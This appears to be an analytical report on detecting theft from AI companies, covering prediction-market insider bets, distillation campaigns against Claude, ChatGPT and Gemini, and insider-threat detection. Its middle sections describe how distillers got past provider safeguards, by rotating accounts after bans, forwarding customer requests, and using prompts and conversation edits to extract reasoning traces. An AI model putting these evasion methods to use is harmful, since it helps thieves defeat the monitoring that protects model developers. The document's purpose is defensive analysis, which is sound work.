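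In February 2026 Wired reported, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential company information in connection with prediction markets. Wired said OpenAI did not disclose the employee's name or the trades. It also cited Unusual Whales, a financial data company, which had flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023. Unusual Whales' criteria included account age, trading history and bet size. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 wallets with no history bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome.

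In a smaller case in December 2025, several accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by December 13, according to Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, and four of the accounts made more than $13,000 between them.

The employee was dismissed, but these reports don't connect them to any of the flagged wallets. The 13 wallets could belong to 13 people or to one. The count also includes only new wallets that bet correctly. Thirteen correct bets would be striking if 15 new wallets had appeared in those 40 hours, but unremarkable if 200 had. Honest gamblers also arrive when rumours of a launch spread.

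Copycats make these patterns harder to interpret. Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) examined 12,355 Polymarket wallets that had placed long-shot bets and classified 556 of them as potential insiders. It identified 152 suspicious wallets in markets on military events. Gillison's *More than 150 Polymarket wallets may have traded on military secrets* (2026) reports that other bettors copied these wallets. Someone who copies an insider bets at nearly the same time without knowing any secret, so a cluster of early bets may come from one insider and a dozen copycats.

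Investigators have made more progress when they could identify the person behind an account. Kalshi noticed a user who had traded about $4,000 with "near-perfect" success on markets about the YouTube star MrBeast. The Associated Press (2026) reports that he was a video editor at MrBeast's company, which explained his success. Kalshi fined him $20,000 and suspended him for two years, and his employer fired him.

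Bets on Polymarket have also led to criminal charges. US authorities charged a Google employee who had won over $1 million, allegedly by using company data (Hively 2026, *FBI Claims Google Employee Won Over $1M On Polymarket Bets*). A soldier also faces charges, accused of turning $33,000 into more than $400,000 on contracts predicting the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro (Tupikova 2026, *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*). These are accusations so far, and the rules are still being settled. Prediction markets at first seemed to welcome informed bets, according to Gizmodo, but in late March 2026 Polymarket published rules against trading on stolen information or illegal tips (Fortune 2026).

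These bets on launch dates show that employees of AI companies can be tempted to misuse secrets, but none of them shows that anyone took a model's weights or outputs. A company that sees early bets on its own launch has an advantage over outside analysts because it can list the people who knew the date.

### What an AI company can check

Investigators can improve a detector only if they find out which of its alarms were right. Banks get much of this feedback from their customers. When a cardholder sees an unfamiliar payment on a statement and disputes it, the bank may reverse the payment, which is called a chargeback. Within weeks, the fraud team has another labelled case, meaning one where it knows whether the payment was fraudulent.

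Facebook had no such complaints. Beutel and colleagues point out that nobody can know whether a single like is sincere. Facebook's staff instead investigated whole groups of accounts, which could lead them to a malicious browser extension or show that 450 accounts were all advertising diet pills. Facebook could also challenge suspicious accounts with a puzzle or a text message, though this didn't always work. Between 5 and 15 percent of the accounts that SynchroTrap caught were caught twice, in some cases because someone had passed the challenge.

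An AI company's feedback depends on the kind of theft.

| | Cases to learn from | Date to test around | How to check a suspicion | What may stay unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake social-network accounts | Millions of accounts | None needed | Inspect posts, devices and addresses | How many small groups escaped |
| Trading before takeovers | Hundreds of deals | The announcement | Obtain traders' names and records | Who passed on the secret |
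| Unauthorised use of a model | Probably many accounts | A known password breach, if any | Ask the account holder or payment firm | Who a reseller's customers are |
| Distillation campaign | A few disclosed campaigns | The company's own model releases | Read the requests and compare payment details | Whether anyone trained a model on the replies |
| Copying of weights | One or two known leaks | A resignation or known breach | Examine file logs and staff devices | Whether a copy exists elsewhere |

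Unauthorised use is the closest to ordinary fraud. A customer whose password has been stolen may notice the bill, and the owner of a stolen card may dispute the charge. Either report gives the company a labelled case fairly soon. The company gets fewer such reports about resellers, because their customers want the access they are paying for and have little reason to complain.

In a distillation campaign, the company can investigate a group of accounts much as Facebook did, by examining their requests and the machines and payment cards behind them. This may prove that one organisation controls the accounts. But the training happens on someone else's computers, so the company may never learn whether a suspicious customer was building a rival model or running a very large test. SynchroTrap's method also can't match accounts unless they share an address, card or other detail that the company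 records.

Security teams get hardly any feedback on weight theft, because no customer receives a strange bill and the thief has good reason to keep quiet. With so few known leaks, no team can measure how often its alarms are right. Looking for 20 or 200 accounts acting together is also less likely to help, because a single employee or intruder can copy the weights.

Market regulators have two further advantages. From a takeover announcement, they learn both that there was a secret and when it became public. An AI company knows the dates of its own releases and staff departures, but no announcement follows a successful theft. The nearest equivalent is a rival's release of a suspiciously similar model, which comes after the training is finished. Regulators can also compel brokers to hand over records. An AI company can search its own systems and ask its partners for help, but it would usually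 need a court or the police to obtain a reseller's customer list. Its position is more like Kalshi's if it verifies its customers' identities, and closer to that of someone watching Polymarket's ledger if it knows them only by an email address and a prepaid card.

A company that has too few real cases can create artificial ones. Beutel and colleagues planted 20 attacks at a time in an artificial network with 410 million likes and ran CopyCatch once on each version. It caught nearly all the attackers in the larger attacks but had trouble with attacks that only just met its definition of lockstep. An AI company could similarly have staff run mock distillation campaigns or copy dummy weight files, and measure how often the alarm goes off and how long it takes. These tests can't measure precision, though, and staff may not behave as a real thief would.

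## Did timing give away the distillation campaigns of 2025 and 2026?

Between February and October 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and three US agencies described about a dozen distillation campaigns, which are the closest thing AI companies have to a set of known cases. In several of them, timing helped investigators connect accounts or identify the organisation behind them. Anthropic has published the most detail, but it never says that unusual timing first alerted it to a campaign. It may have used such alerts without revealing them, since companies have good reason to keep their detection methods secret.

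### The three campaigns disclosed in February

Timing seems to have mattered most in DeepSeek's case. Anthropic saw synchronised traffic, identical usage patterns and shared payment methods across DeepSeek's accounts, and took these as a sign of load balancing, which means sharing out requests so that no single account carries too many. Accounts that draw on one queue of requests tend to start when it fills, stop when it empties and do similar amounts of work in between.

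DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest of the three, with about 150,000 exchanges, or less than 1 percent of their combined total. It would not have stood out on a chart of Claude's overall usage, so synchronized activity can reveal a campaign too small to detect by volume. Honest businesses can also run synchronized accounts, but Anthropic had stronger evidence from the requests themselves. Many were prompts for Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which is useful for training another model, and Anthropic used the requests' metadata to trace them to specific DeepSeek researchers.

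Anthropic mentions no timing evidence against Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models. It identified Moonshot by matching technical data from the requests with the public profiles of Moonshot's senior staff. Moonshot collected 3.4 million exchanges through hundreds of accounts of different types, and Anthropic says this variety made it harder to recognise them as one operation. The variety would also make the accounts' timing harder to compare, because a monthly subscription and a cloud account have different limits and normal patterns of use.

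The MiniMax campaign was the largest, with 13 million exchanges, and Anthropic detected it before MiniMax had released the model it was training. MiniMax's rapid move to Anthropic's new model is only weak evidence of distillation, since some software selects the newest model automatically and many legitimate accounts may switch on the first day. Hundreds of apparently unrelated accounts moving the same share of their traffic in the same hour would be stronger evidence.

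The match with MiniMax's product roadmap is useful only because Anthropic already suspected MiniMax. If a dozen laboratories each released a model about every two months, on unrelated dates, a search through all their roadmaps would have about a 94 percent chance of finding a release in the two weeks after a campaign ended. For a single laboratory named in advance, the chance would be about 21 percent, so a match would raise the odds of its guilt almost fivefold at most.

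### Alibaba's two totals

In June 2026, Anthropic accused operators linked to the Chinese technology group Alibaba of extracting responses from Claude, according to Ofonagoro (2026), in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. The accusation covered 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. Three months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) put the total at more than 151 million and called the campaign the largest Anthropic had measured.

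Anthropic doesn't reconcile the two totals, but they cover different periods. The first covers the 45 days to June 5 and the second covers the 92 days from May through July, so they overlap by 36 days. If the first count was complete, at least 122 million exchanges came after June 5, or about 2.2 million a day for eight weeks, compared with 640,000 a day in the first period. Both totals could be right, since Anthropic reports a peak of nearly 3 million a day.

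In that case, the campaign more than tripled its pace after the first count and continued after Anthropic's public accusation. Anthropic may instead have connected more accounts to Alibaba later and added their earlier traffic to the total. The June figure would then show how much of a campaign investigators can miss even when they know it exists.

Alibaba's software made its requests easy to recognise by adding the same instruction to each one. The instruction told Claude to write out its reasoning trace, the working that a model produces before its final answer. Investigators who know the wording of such an instruction can search for it in old and new requests, whether the requests arrived in a burst or over three months.

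### Why a limit on each account misses a campaign

The 28.8 million exchanges average about 26 per account per day across 25,000 accounts and 45 days. A programmer could easily send that many in a morning. On the peak day, some 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges, or more than 800 each, which is heavy use for one person but ordinary for a company's automated system.

The same calculation can be done with four other sets of figures. Three come from Anthropic's September report and concern Moonshot, Zhipu (a Chinese laboratory known abroad as Z.ai) and the phone maker Xiaomi. The fourth concerns a campaign against OpenAI that Johnson (2026) describes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*.

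| Activity counted | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign against OpenAI, July 24–25 | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 | 2 |
| Moonshot, forwarded customer requests | 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 6 |
| Xiaomi, March and April | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 | 13 |
| Alibaba, first count | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 45 | 26 |
| Zhipu, one part of its campaign | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | 282 |
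| Alibaba, peak day | 3 million | 3,500 | 1 | 857 |

These averages assume that every account was active every day, which makes some of them too low. Alibaba's accounts sent an average of 1,152 exchanges each during the 45 days of the first count. To reach that average, an account that lasted all 45 days would have sent 26 exchanges a day, but one that Anthropic banned after five days would have sent 230 a day. Because new accounts kept replacing banned ones, the typical account probably sent far more than 26 a day while it was active.

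Even so, a limit on each account would be a poor defence. If a company investigated every account that sent more than 500 exchanges in a day, it would notice the accounts from Alibaba's peak day. But the same 3 million exchanges, spread evenly across all 25,000 accounts, would come to only 120 each, and none of the other averages in the table would reach the limit either. A lower limit would catch more of these accounts, but it would also flag many honest programmers.

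Adding up the usage of a whole group makes small differences easier to see. Suppose that honest accounts send 20 exchanges a day on average, with a standard deviation of 60 because a few are very busy. An account that sends 26 has a z-score of only 0.1. For a group of N accounts, the excess is 6 × N, while the usual spread of the total grows only with the square root of N:

z = (6 × N) / (60 × √N) = 0.1 × √N

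The combined z-score is 1 for 100 accounts, 5 for 2,500 and almost 16 for 25,000. The whole group is plainly unusual even though no single account is. This test works only if the accounts would normally behave independently and the investigators chose the group for some reason other than its usage, such as a shared payment card. If they had picked the busiest accounts, the z-score would be high even without a thief.

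A high total doesn't prove theft either, because the staff of a software company may all use Claude more than average. Synchronized activity is a more specific sign. Suppose a million unrelated accounts each send 26 exchanges a day, each in a different minute chosen at random from the day's 1,440. Any two of them would be active in the same minute about once every two days. Among all 500 billion pairs, only about one would match in ten or more minutes on a given day. Two accounts run by one program could easily match that often.

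But real customers don't choose their minutes at random. If the same million people all worked in the same eight hours, about 50,000 pairs would match ten or more times by chance. Automated jobs that start on the hour would add many more. An AI company therefore needs to narrow the search before it compares timings, much as Facebook's SynchroTrap compared only actions that shared an internet address or a similar object. DeepSeek's shared payment methods would have worked well for this.

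### When a ban moves the traffic

Anthropic chose when to ban the pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts used in the Alibaba campaign, and Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool after the ban. Just Security reports that in the campaigns disclosed in February, new accounts similarly replaced banned ones within hours.

The time of a ban is better for an event study than the date of a model release because honest customers have no reason to react to a ban. Suppose 2 percent of honest accounts happen to double their traffic in any six-hour period. Among a million accounts, 20,000 would do so just after a ban, which is far too many to investigate. But if the company bans groups of accounts on three unrelated dates, only about eight honest accounts should double their traffic all three times. An account that took over the thief's work after each ban would be on the same short list.

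The real list would be longer, since some honest customers' traffic is erratic and often doubles. The method also can't give the first warning, because the company must find some of the thief's accounts before it can ban them. And it may lead to a reseller with several customers. Anthropic found that some of the accounts in Alibaba's two pools had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a rise in their traffic after a ban wouldn't necessarily come from Alibaba.

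### Campaigns with the rhythm of real customers

Moonshot later collected exchanges in a way that looks much more natural. According to Anthropic's September report, Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its own customers' requests to Claude, showed them Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Anthropic attributed 23 million exchanges to Moonshot between May and July. DeepSeek did the same with some of its customers, and Anthropic counted 12.1 million of its exchanges in 14 days of July, or about 860,000 a day. That daily figure is nearly six times the total for the DeepSeek campaign disclosed in February.

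Forwarded requests arrive when real people send them, so traffic is heavy in the morning and light at night. An alarm for accounts that are active around the clock would probably miss them. Checking whether an account's active hours fit its apparent time zone would not help much either. Most of Moonshot's fraudulent accounts appeared to be in Singapore, which keeps the same time as Beijing, and Japan, which is one hour ahead, so a Chinese customer's working day would look almost normal for either place.

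The content would still look odd, because each account would carry the unrelated work of many people. In one case, a user whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military asked a model they believed was Kimi to analyse surveillance footage. An engineer at a large state-owned company revealed internal code and working passwords. Someone reading these requests might well wonder why they came from the same network, even if each had arrived at a reasonable hour.

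The timing of Xiaomi's campaign was more suggestive. Xiaomi offered a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model, extended it, and began most of its distillation of Claude just as the trial was ending. It fed saved conversations from its own users into Claude and kept the results as training data. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi may have offered the trial partly to gather these conversations. That would explain the timing, but so would Xiaomi offering the trial to attract customers and only later deciding to reuse their conversations.

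SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought some of its material from outside data vendors, who sold transcripts saved by services that pass customers' requests to Claude. The customers had made those requests perhaps months before SenseTime bought the transcripts. Anthropic's logs might reveal which services collected the data, but they could not show when or to whom the vendors sold it.

One unnamed laboratory gave a better opportunity for early warning. Before a larger distillation campaign, it sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to try to extract its reasoning. Most failed, and the laboratory then used the successful techniques at scale. Thousands of failed attempts to extract reasoning are very unlike normal use, but a company could hardly recognise them from timing alone, because it would have to read the requests to see what the sender was attempting.

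### The campaigns against OpenAI and Google

OpenAI had complained about distillation before its July case. According to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, OpenAI sent a memo to a US House committee on February 12, 2026, accusing DeepSeek of using new methods to hide its activity and routing requests through other services. The July campaign is more useful here because OpenAI published dates and numbers for it.

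Johnson reports that the activity began at a low level on July 1 and grew gradually. On July 24 and 25, OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that matched a pattern of attempts to extract protected reasoning. By July 28, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000, and OpenAI said it had fully disrupted the operation.

An average of four prompts per user over two days is fewer than many people send in one conversation. A surge of 16,000 prompts would be too small to notice in the total traffic of a service with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI could see the growth because it was counting only users whose requests matched the extraction pattern. Within that group, a rise from 4,000 to 15,000 users in about three days would be easy to notice.

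The dates allow two different estimates of how long OpenAI took to detect the campaign. Johnson says that OpenAI "first spotted" the activity on July 1, which would mean that it noticed almost at once and took four weeks to respond. But OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says only that the earliest activity it observed occurred in the first week of July, and investigators may have found that activity later by searching old logs. If the surge on July 24 was the first alarm, detection took about three weeks, although most of the prompts may have come near the end of that period.

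OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot, but said it was unclear whether all of it was related. Johnson notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for this. Anthropic independently described Moonshot using a very similar method against Claude, which gives OpenAI's claim some support, but not much, because Anthropic saw DeepSeek use the method too, and outside researchers reported a similar weakness to OpenAI in August.

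Google has also reported a campaign of more than 100,000 requests against its Gemini models, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign would have sent that many in about 50 minutes. An honest company could send 100,000 requests while deciding whether to buy the service. The number is therefore weak evidence of distillation unless the requests or the accounts behind them suggest that someone was collecting training data.

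### What the US agencies tell companies to watch

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI jointly published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, which recommends watching three aspects of usage.

The first signal is the ratio of usage to subscription price. The agencies say that Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. If a subscription costs $200 a month and its owner uses services that would cost $300 at the normal price per request, the ratio is 1.5. If ten developers share it and use $3,000 worth, the ratio is 15. This signal would be less useful for customers who pay for each request, because their bills rise with their usage.

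The second is maximum usage from a new account, which might have revealed accounts like those active on Alibaba's peak day. It would have been unlikely to reveal the users in OpenAI's case, who sent only about two matching prompts a day.

The third is throughput, or traffic per hour, as high as a large business's. This could expose an account whose owner claims to be a student but which sends as much traffic as a bank's customer-service system. If a campaign were spread over thousands of accounts, the company would have to link them before it could measure their combined throughput.

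The agencies describe campaigns that switch automatically to another route when a company blocks one and spread their requests over several model companies and cloud providers. OpenAI might therefore see only a small part of a campaign that also uses Claude and Gemini. The agencies advise comparing activity across companies, which could show, for instance, that requests to Gemini rose an hour after Anthropic banned a group of accounts.

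The same document dates DeepSeek's distillation to late 2024, Moonshot's to mid-2025, and Alibaba's and MiniMax's to late 2025. By that account, DeepSeek had been distilling American models for more than a year before Anthropic's first disclosure. The activity may have been noticed earlier, because companies often investigate for months before they publish anything, and Microsoft had already seen suspicious activity at OpenAI in 2024.

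The agencies' dates also need some caution. The agencies say that DeepSeek used several American models to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. Their list includes OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so neither model could have helped to train the original version. The agencies may have included them because of later versions of V3, but the stated period would still be wrong.

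### Bans within two hours

Anthropic reported much faster action in October 2026. 许 (2026) writes in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that the company had banned tens of thousands of accounts connected with distillation, some less than two hours after they began an attack. By comparison, OpenAI's July campaign lasted three or four weeks.

It is unclear how typical those accounts were, since "some" could mean half of them or a few dozen. The two hours also seem to be counted from when an account began its attack, and the campaign behind it may have begun much earlier. A thief who replaces each banned account could keep a campaign going for months even if no account lasted more than a few hours. At the average rate on Alibaba's peak day, each account would send about 70 exchanges in two hours.

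The quick bans probably resulted more from the content of requests than from their timing. 许 describes a two-stage classifier that looks for and blocks attempts to extract reasoning. According to Anthropic, it wrongly blocks fewer than one in 1,000 legitimate requests. A program that checks content can flag the first suspicious request, while a timing detector needs enough activity to compare.

Anthropic's other new defences limit what a thief can get from each exchange. For example, new API accounts can no longer edit earlier parts of a conversation with its latest models, which had been a common way to make Claude reveal its reasoning. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests that the new methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce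 AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that the number of reasoning tokens (short pieces of text, often words or parts of words) they extract has fallen by a factor of 10 to 100.

This is a large reduction if the early evidence holds up, and it doesn't depend on detecting unusual request times. But Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises. If some distillers have changed their methods and now escape its detectors, the true reduction is smaller. Timing could provide an independent check, since a group of accounts that still showed synchronised activity but no longer triggered the classifier would be worth investigating.

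### What the volumes prove

China's Ministry of Commerce answered the agencies on September 9. It defended distillation as a neutral technique and said the accusations lacked factual and legal grounds, according to eSecurity Planet. Outsiders can check little of the published evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI have released totals and descriptions, but an independent investigator would need the logs, payment records and technical data to confirm who sent the requests.

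Some critics have little sympathy for the American companies. The Decoder introduced the complaints of Google and OpenAI with "yes, you read that right", presumably because both have been accused of training models on other people's work without permission. The charge of hypocrisy is fair, but it has no bearing on whether the accounts were fraudulent or who controlled them.

A stronger objection is that the totals don't show how much training data anyone obtained. Anthropic's own report contains good reasons for doubt:

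- Most of the 3 million exchanges that it attributed to Zhipu over ten days in June served to clean up material that Zhipu had already extracted.
- Moonshot's total includes requests that it forwarded for its customers, and Anthropic says only that it saved at least a portion of them.
- Alibaba also used Claude to build software for its own AI research.

According to the US agencies, MiniMax also used Claude for ordinary programming, so some of the traffic was unauthorised use of the service rather than distillation. The totals could also be too low, because they leave out transcripts that laboratories bought from others.

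The agencies go further than Anthropic and argue that the campaigns' scale and sophistication show that distillation is the "critical core" of Chinese AI development. Scale alone can't show this, because a company might find most of 100 million exchanges useless or learn a great deal from 150,000. Measuring the effect would require comparing a laboratory's model with a version trained without the collected exchanges, which only the laboratory could do.

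Anthropic says that in experiments with its own models, distillation brought significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software faults, a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent, compared with 71.8 percent for one trained on summaries. This is good evidence that reasoning traces are worth stealing. It doesn't show how much a particular Chinese model gained, since that also depends on how good the model was beforehand and what its developers did with the data.

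## Can timing reveal an insider who takes weights or secrets?

An insider may need only their work account, while a distillation campaign may need thousands of accounts. Insiders also have a badge, a company laptop and good reasons to open sensitive files, so a theft may look like slightly busier than normal work. To catch an insider, a company has to search its records about its own staff. The best-known pattern in these records is an employee copying files shortly before leaving the company.

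### How an insider-threat programme works

An insider-threat programme is a company's system for spotting insiders who misuse their access. It brings together records that different departments usually keep apart:

- File and network logs show what each person opened or copied, when, and where it went.
- Badge readers show when each person entered a building or a restricted room.
- Travel records cover business trips and any private trips that staff have to report.
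- Human resources (HR) knows about resignations, dismissals, disputes and contracts that are about to end.

Most entries in these records mean nothing by themselves but become more useful when combined. For example, if someone's badge opens a door in California while their laptop is connected to the network from Beijing, at least one of the two records is misleading.

The software usually compares each person with two baselines, their own past and a peer group with similar jobs. Suppose an engineer normally opens 40 files a day, with a standard deviation of 15, and one day opens 130. The z-score against the engineer's own past is (130 − 40) / 15 = 6, which looks alarming. But if the rest of the team opened about 120 files each that day, with a standard deviation of 20, the z-score against the peer group is only (130 − 120) / 20 = 0.5. Perhaps the team was moving a project to a new server.

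Comparing employees with their peers also helps detect slow theft, which becomes part of the thief's personal baseline. If an employee has copied a few files every evening for a year, only a comparison with colleagues would show that this is unusual. But the one person who maintains the backups will look unusual in that comparison every day, so a programme needs both baselines and someone who knows what each job involves.

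Reviewing a departing employee's activity usually involves people outside the security team. *Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders* (Moore, McIntire and colleagues, 2013) describes how the review should work. HR tells the IT staff that the person is leaving, and the IT staff examine the person's access to valuable information. They report anything suspicious to the data owner, the manager responsible for that information, who helps decide how to respond. The company can then raise the matter at the exit interview. Employees must have agreed to such reviews in advance, and the company must treat all employees consistently.

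Moore and colleagues assume that a company can log everyone's activity but has time to examine only a few people closely. One way to choose them is to pick employees who resign.

### Theft in the weeks before departure

The main evidence for watching people who resign comes from CERT, a security programme at Carnegie Mellon University that collects insider cases from US courts. In a set of 48 intellectual property thefts, more than half of the insiders took at least some of the material within 30 days of leaving.

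Moore and colleagues then estimated how far back a company should look. CERT's database held 93 such thefts by that time, but only 26 had the right sequence of events and exact dates. For each of the 26, the researchers counted the days between the last known theft and the employee's departure. They fitted a curve to these gaps, which gives

share of last thefts in the final d days = 1 − (1 − p)^d

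where p is 0.02049. For the final 60 days the formula gives 71 percent, and the researchers' simulation gave about 70. Reviewing only the final three weeks would cover about a third of the last thefts, while extending the review beyond about 130 days would add very little.

Suppose a thief works at a company for four years, or 1,460 days, and there is a 70 percent chance that the last theft falls in the final 60 days. Each of those 60 days is then, on average, about 54 times as likely to be the date of the last theft as an earlier day. A company that can examine only a small part of each employee's history should therefore start with the final days of employment.

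However, the 70 percent figure is uncertain. It comes from a curve fitted to a sample of only 26, and the fit is poor. If the curve were right, a mismatch this large would arise by chance less than 2 percent of the time. Moore and colleagues used it because the other curves they tried were worse. The figure also assumes that reviewers recognise every theft they look at, but the researchers left how to distinguish theft from ordinary work to later research.

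All 26 insiders had left before anyone discovered the theft, so the sample excludes people who were caught while they still worked there. It also excludes people who left without stealing anything. Many honest people tidy up their files or save samples of their work before changing jobs, and a study of thieves alone can't be used to estimate how many of them a reviewer would wrongly suspect.

For early warning, the study's most important limitation is that it dates only the last theft. If an employee copied files for two years and took one more document in the final week, the case would count as a success for a 60-day review. The review would identify the thief, but long after most of the material was taken.

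A review triggered by a resignation also starts late. If employees give two weeks' notice, then by the formula about 25 percent of last thefts fall between the resignation and the final day. Another 46 percent fall in the 46 days before the resignation, when the company doesn't yet know the person is leaving. The company can find these earlier thefts only by searching old logs, so it must keep them for at least as long as the review period.

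### Tests on simulated and real staff

Researchers who build insider-threat detectors seldom have real employee data to test them on, because companies are reluctant to share their staff's emails and file logs. Most use data that CERT generated for an imaginary organisation. One popular version, r4.2, contains 17 months of activity by 1,000 simulated employees, 70 of them malicious, according to *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025).

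As with WeChat's new accounts, such a high base rate makes a detector look better than it is. Suppose a detector flags 90 percent of malicious employees and 5 percent of innocent ones. On the simulated staff, it would flag 63 malicious people and about 47 innocent ones, so about 58 percent of its alarms would be real. In a company with 5,000 employees and one thief, it would flag about 250 innocent people and probably the thief, so fewer than one alarm in 250 would be real.

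The simulated employees are also simpler than real ones. *Chimera* (2025) points out that people designed both the normal behaviour and the threats in such data, so neither comes from a real office. A detector may learn the rules of the simulation and fail when a real employee has a sick child, a new manager or a deadline. According to *OrgForge-IT* (2026), CERT's data also lacks thefts in which the insider gathers material in several stages, and has no workplace chat or other records that modern software teams produce.

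Some detectors depend on records known to be free of malicious activity, which a real company can't supply. *User-Based Sequential Modeling* trained its model only on activity known to be innocent, which is easy when the dataset's creators have labelled every malicious act. A company's logs from last year may include the activity of a thief it hasn't found, and training on them can ruin a detector, as the tests on API traffic showed.

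Recent systems have reduced false alarms on CERT's data, though not to a comfortable level. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) reports cutting them from about 80 a day to just over six by requiring several kinds of evidence, including emails and sequences of actions. At the same rate per person, a company of 5,000 would still have about 32 a day. The paper mistakenly describes CERT's data as coming from a real enterprise and treats the result as evidence that its method works outside its own simulation, but CERT's data is also simulated, so the result shows only that the method works on a second simulation.

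PRODIGAL, a project by the defence contractor SAIC and four universities, came closer to real conditions. In 2013 its researchers reported tests on two months of computer activity from about 5,500 employees of a real company, with about 5.5 million recorded actions a day. An independent red team, which plays the attacker in a test, had inserted invented malicious activity into the data. The system calculated more than 100 features of each person's behaviour and ranked user-days, meaning one person's activity on one day.

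Its best result was an area under the curve of 0.979. This is the chance that the system ranks a randomly chosen malicious user-day above a randomly chosen innocent one, so 0.5 would be guesswork and 1 would be perfect. The score is very good, but it means that, on average, 2.1 percent of innocent user-days rank above a malicious one. With 5,500 employees, an investigator working down each day's list from the top would have to clear about 115 innocent people before reaching a typical culprit.

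PRODIGAL did better at the top of its list, where the 50 most suspicious user-days contained up to 65 times as many malicious ones as 50 chosen at random. At that rate, if one user-day in 1,000 were malicious, about three of the 50 would be. If one in 100,000 were malicious, which may be closer to the truth in most companies, investigators would have to check about 1,500 entries from such lists to find one malicious user-day.

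These results can't be compared directly with those on CERT's data because the systems, measures and threats were different. PRODIGAL's results are more credible because its innocent employees were real, odd habits included. But its thieves were invented, and a real one might have been harder or easier to find. The results are good evidence that software can rank employees for human review, but not that anyone who sets off an alarm is a thief.

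### Linwei Ding at Google

The best-documented case of an insider taking secrets from an AI company is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in May 2019. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that he began stealing three years later, when a young Chinese technology company was courting him. He took chip designs and other information about the hardware and software of the data centres where Google trains its models. Prosecutors did not accuse him of taking model weights.

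The Justice Department announced in March 2024 that Ding had moved files from Google's network to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese AI companies. Prosecutors gave this account of the main dates:

- From May 2022 to May 2023, Ding uploaded more than 500 files to his personal account.
- On December 2, 2023, he uploaded more files to a second account while he was in China. Google noticed.
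- On December 8, he told a Google investigator that he had wanted a record of his work, and agreed to sign a statement that he had deleted the files.
- On December 26, he resigned, giving January 5 as his last day.
- On December 29, Google learned that he had presented himself in Beijing as the head of a start-up. It cut off his access, searched his past activity and found the earlier uploads.

In November 2023, Ding pitched his company on stage at an investment firm's public showcase (The Wire China, 2026).

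Google noticed one upload within six days but took about 19 months to discover the earliest of the others. Prosecutors said Ding had disguised the earlier copies, which probably explains much of the difference. A review of the 60 days before his departure would have reached back only to early November 2023. It would have included the December upload, which Google already knew about, and missed everything he took in the first year.

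On December 8, Google knew that an employee had moved confidential files to a personal account, which was a good reason to search further back in his activity. Apparently it accepted his explanation, and he kept his access for another three weeks. An alarm about one upload should lead a company to search the person's whole history, because he or she may have stolen files earlier without being noticed.

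On several days in December 2023, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building in the United States while Ding was in China. A check for employees who had stopped coming to work would have missed his absence, but comparing the badge scans with the location of his network connections could have exposed it. Camera footage later showed who had used the badge.

In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that he had meant to benefit the Chinese government, but upheld the trade secret counts. Ding received a prison sentence one day short of a year and had to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. He is appealing.

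Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge considered the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Google still needed 19 months to find it, despite the company's resources, so it might never find a more careful theft.

### Xuechen Li at xAI

The case of Xuechen Li fits CERT's pattern almost exactly. Li was one of the first 20 or so engineers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and helped develop its Grok models. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that he copied confidential files from his work laptop to a personal account shortly before leaving for OpenAI.

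| Date in 2025 | What happened, according to xAI |
|---|---|
| July 23 | Li receives $4.7 million from selling xAI shares |
| July 25 | He receives another $2.2 million and copies the files |
| July 28 | He resigns, having already accepted a job at OpenAI |
| August 1 | He works his last day and signs a statement that he has returned everything |
| August 11 | xAI finds the copying in a routine review of security logs and writes to him |
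| August 14–15 | He admits taking the files, in meetings with his lawyer present |
| August 19 | His planned first day at OpenAI |
| August 28 | xAI sues him |

xAI took 17 days to discover the copying, far less than Google needed for Ding's first uploads. It had software designed to catch data leaving the company, and the relevant logs existed even though Li had allegedly deleted records from his own machine. But the routine review came ten days after he had left.

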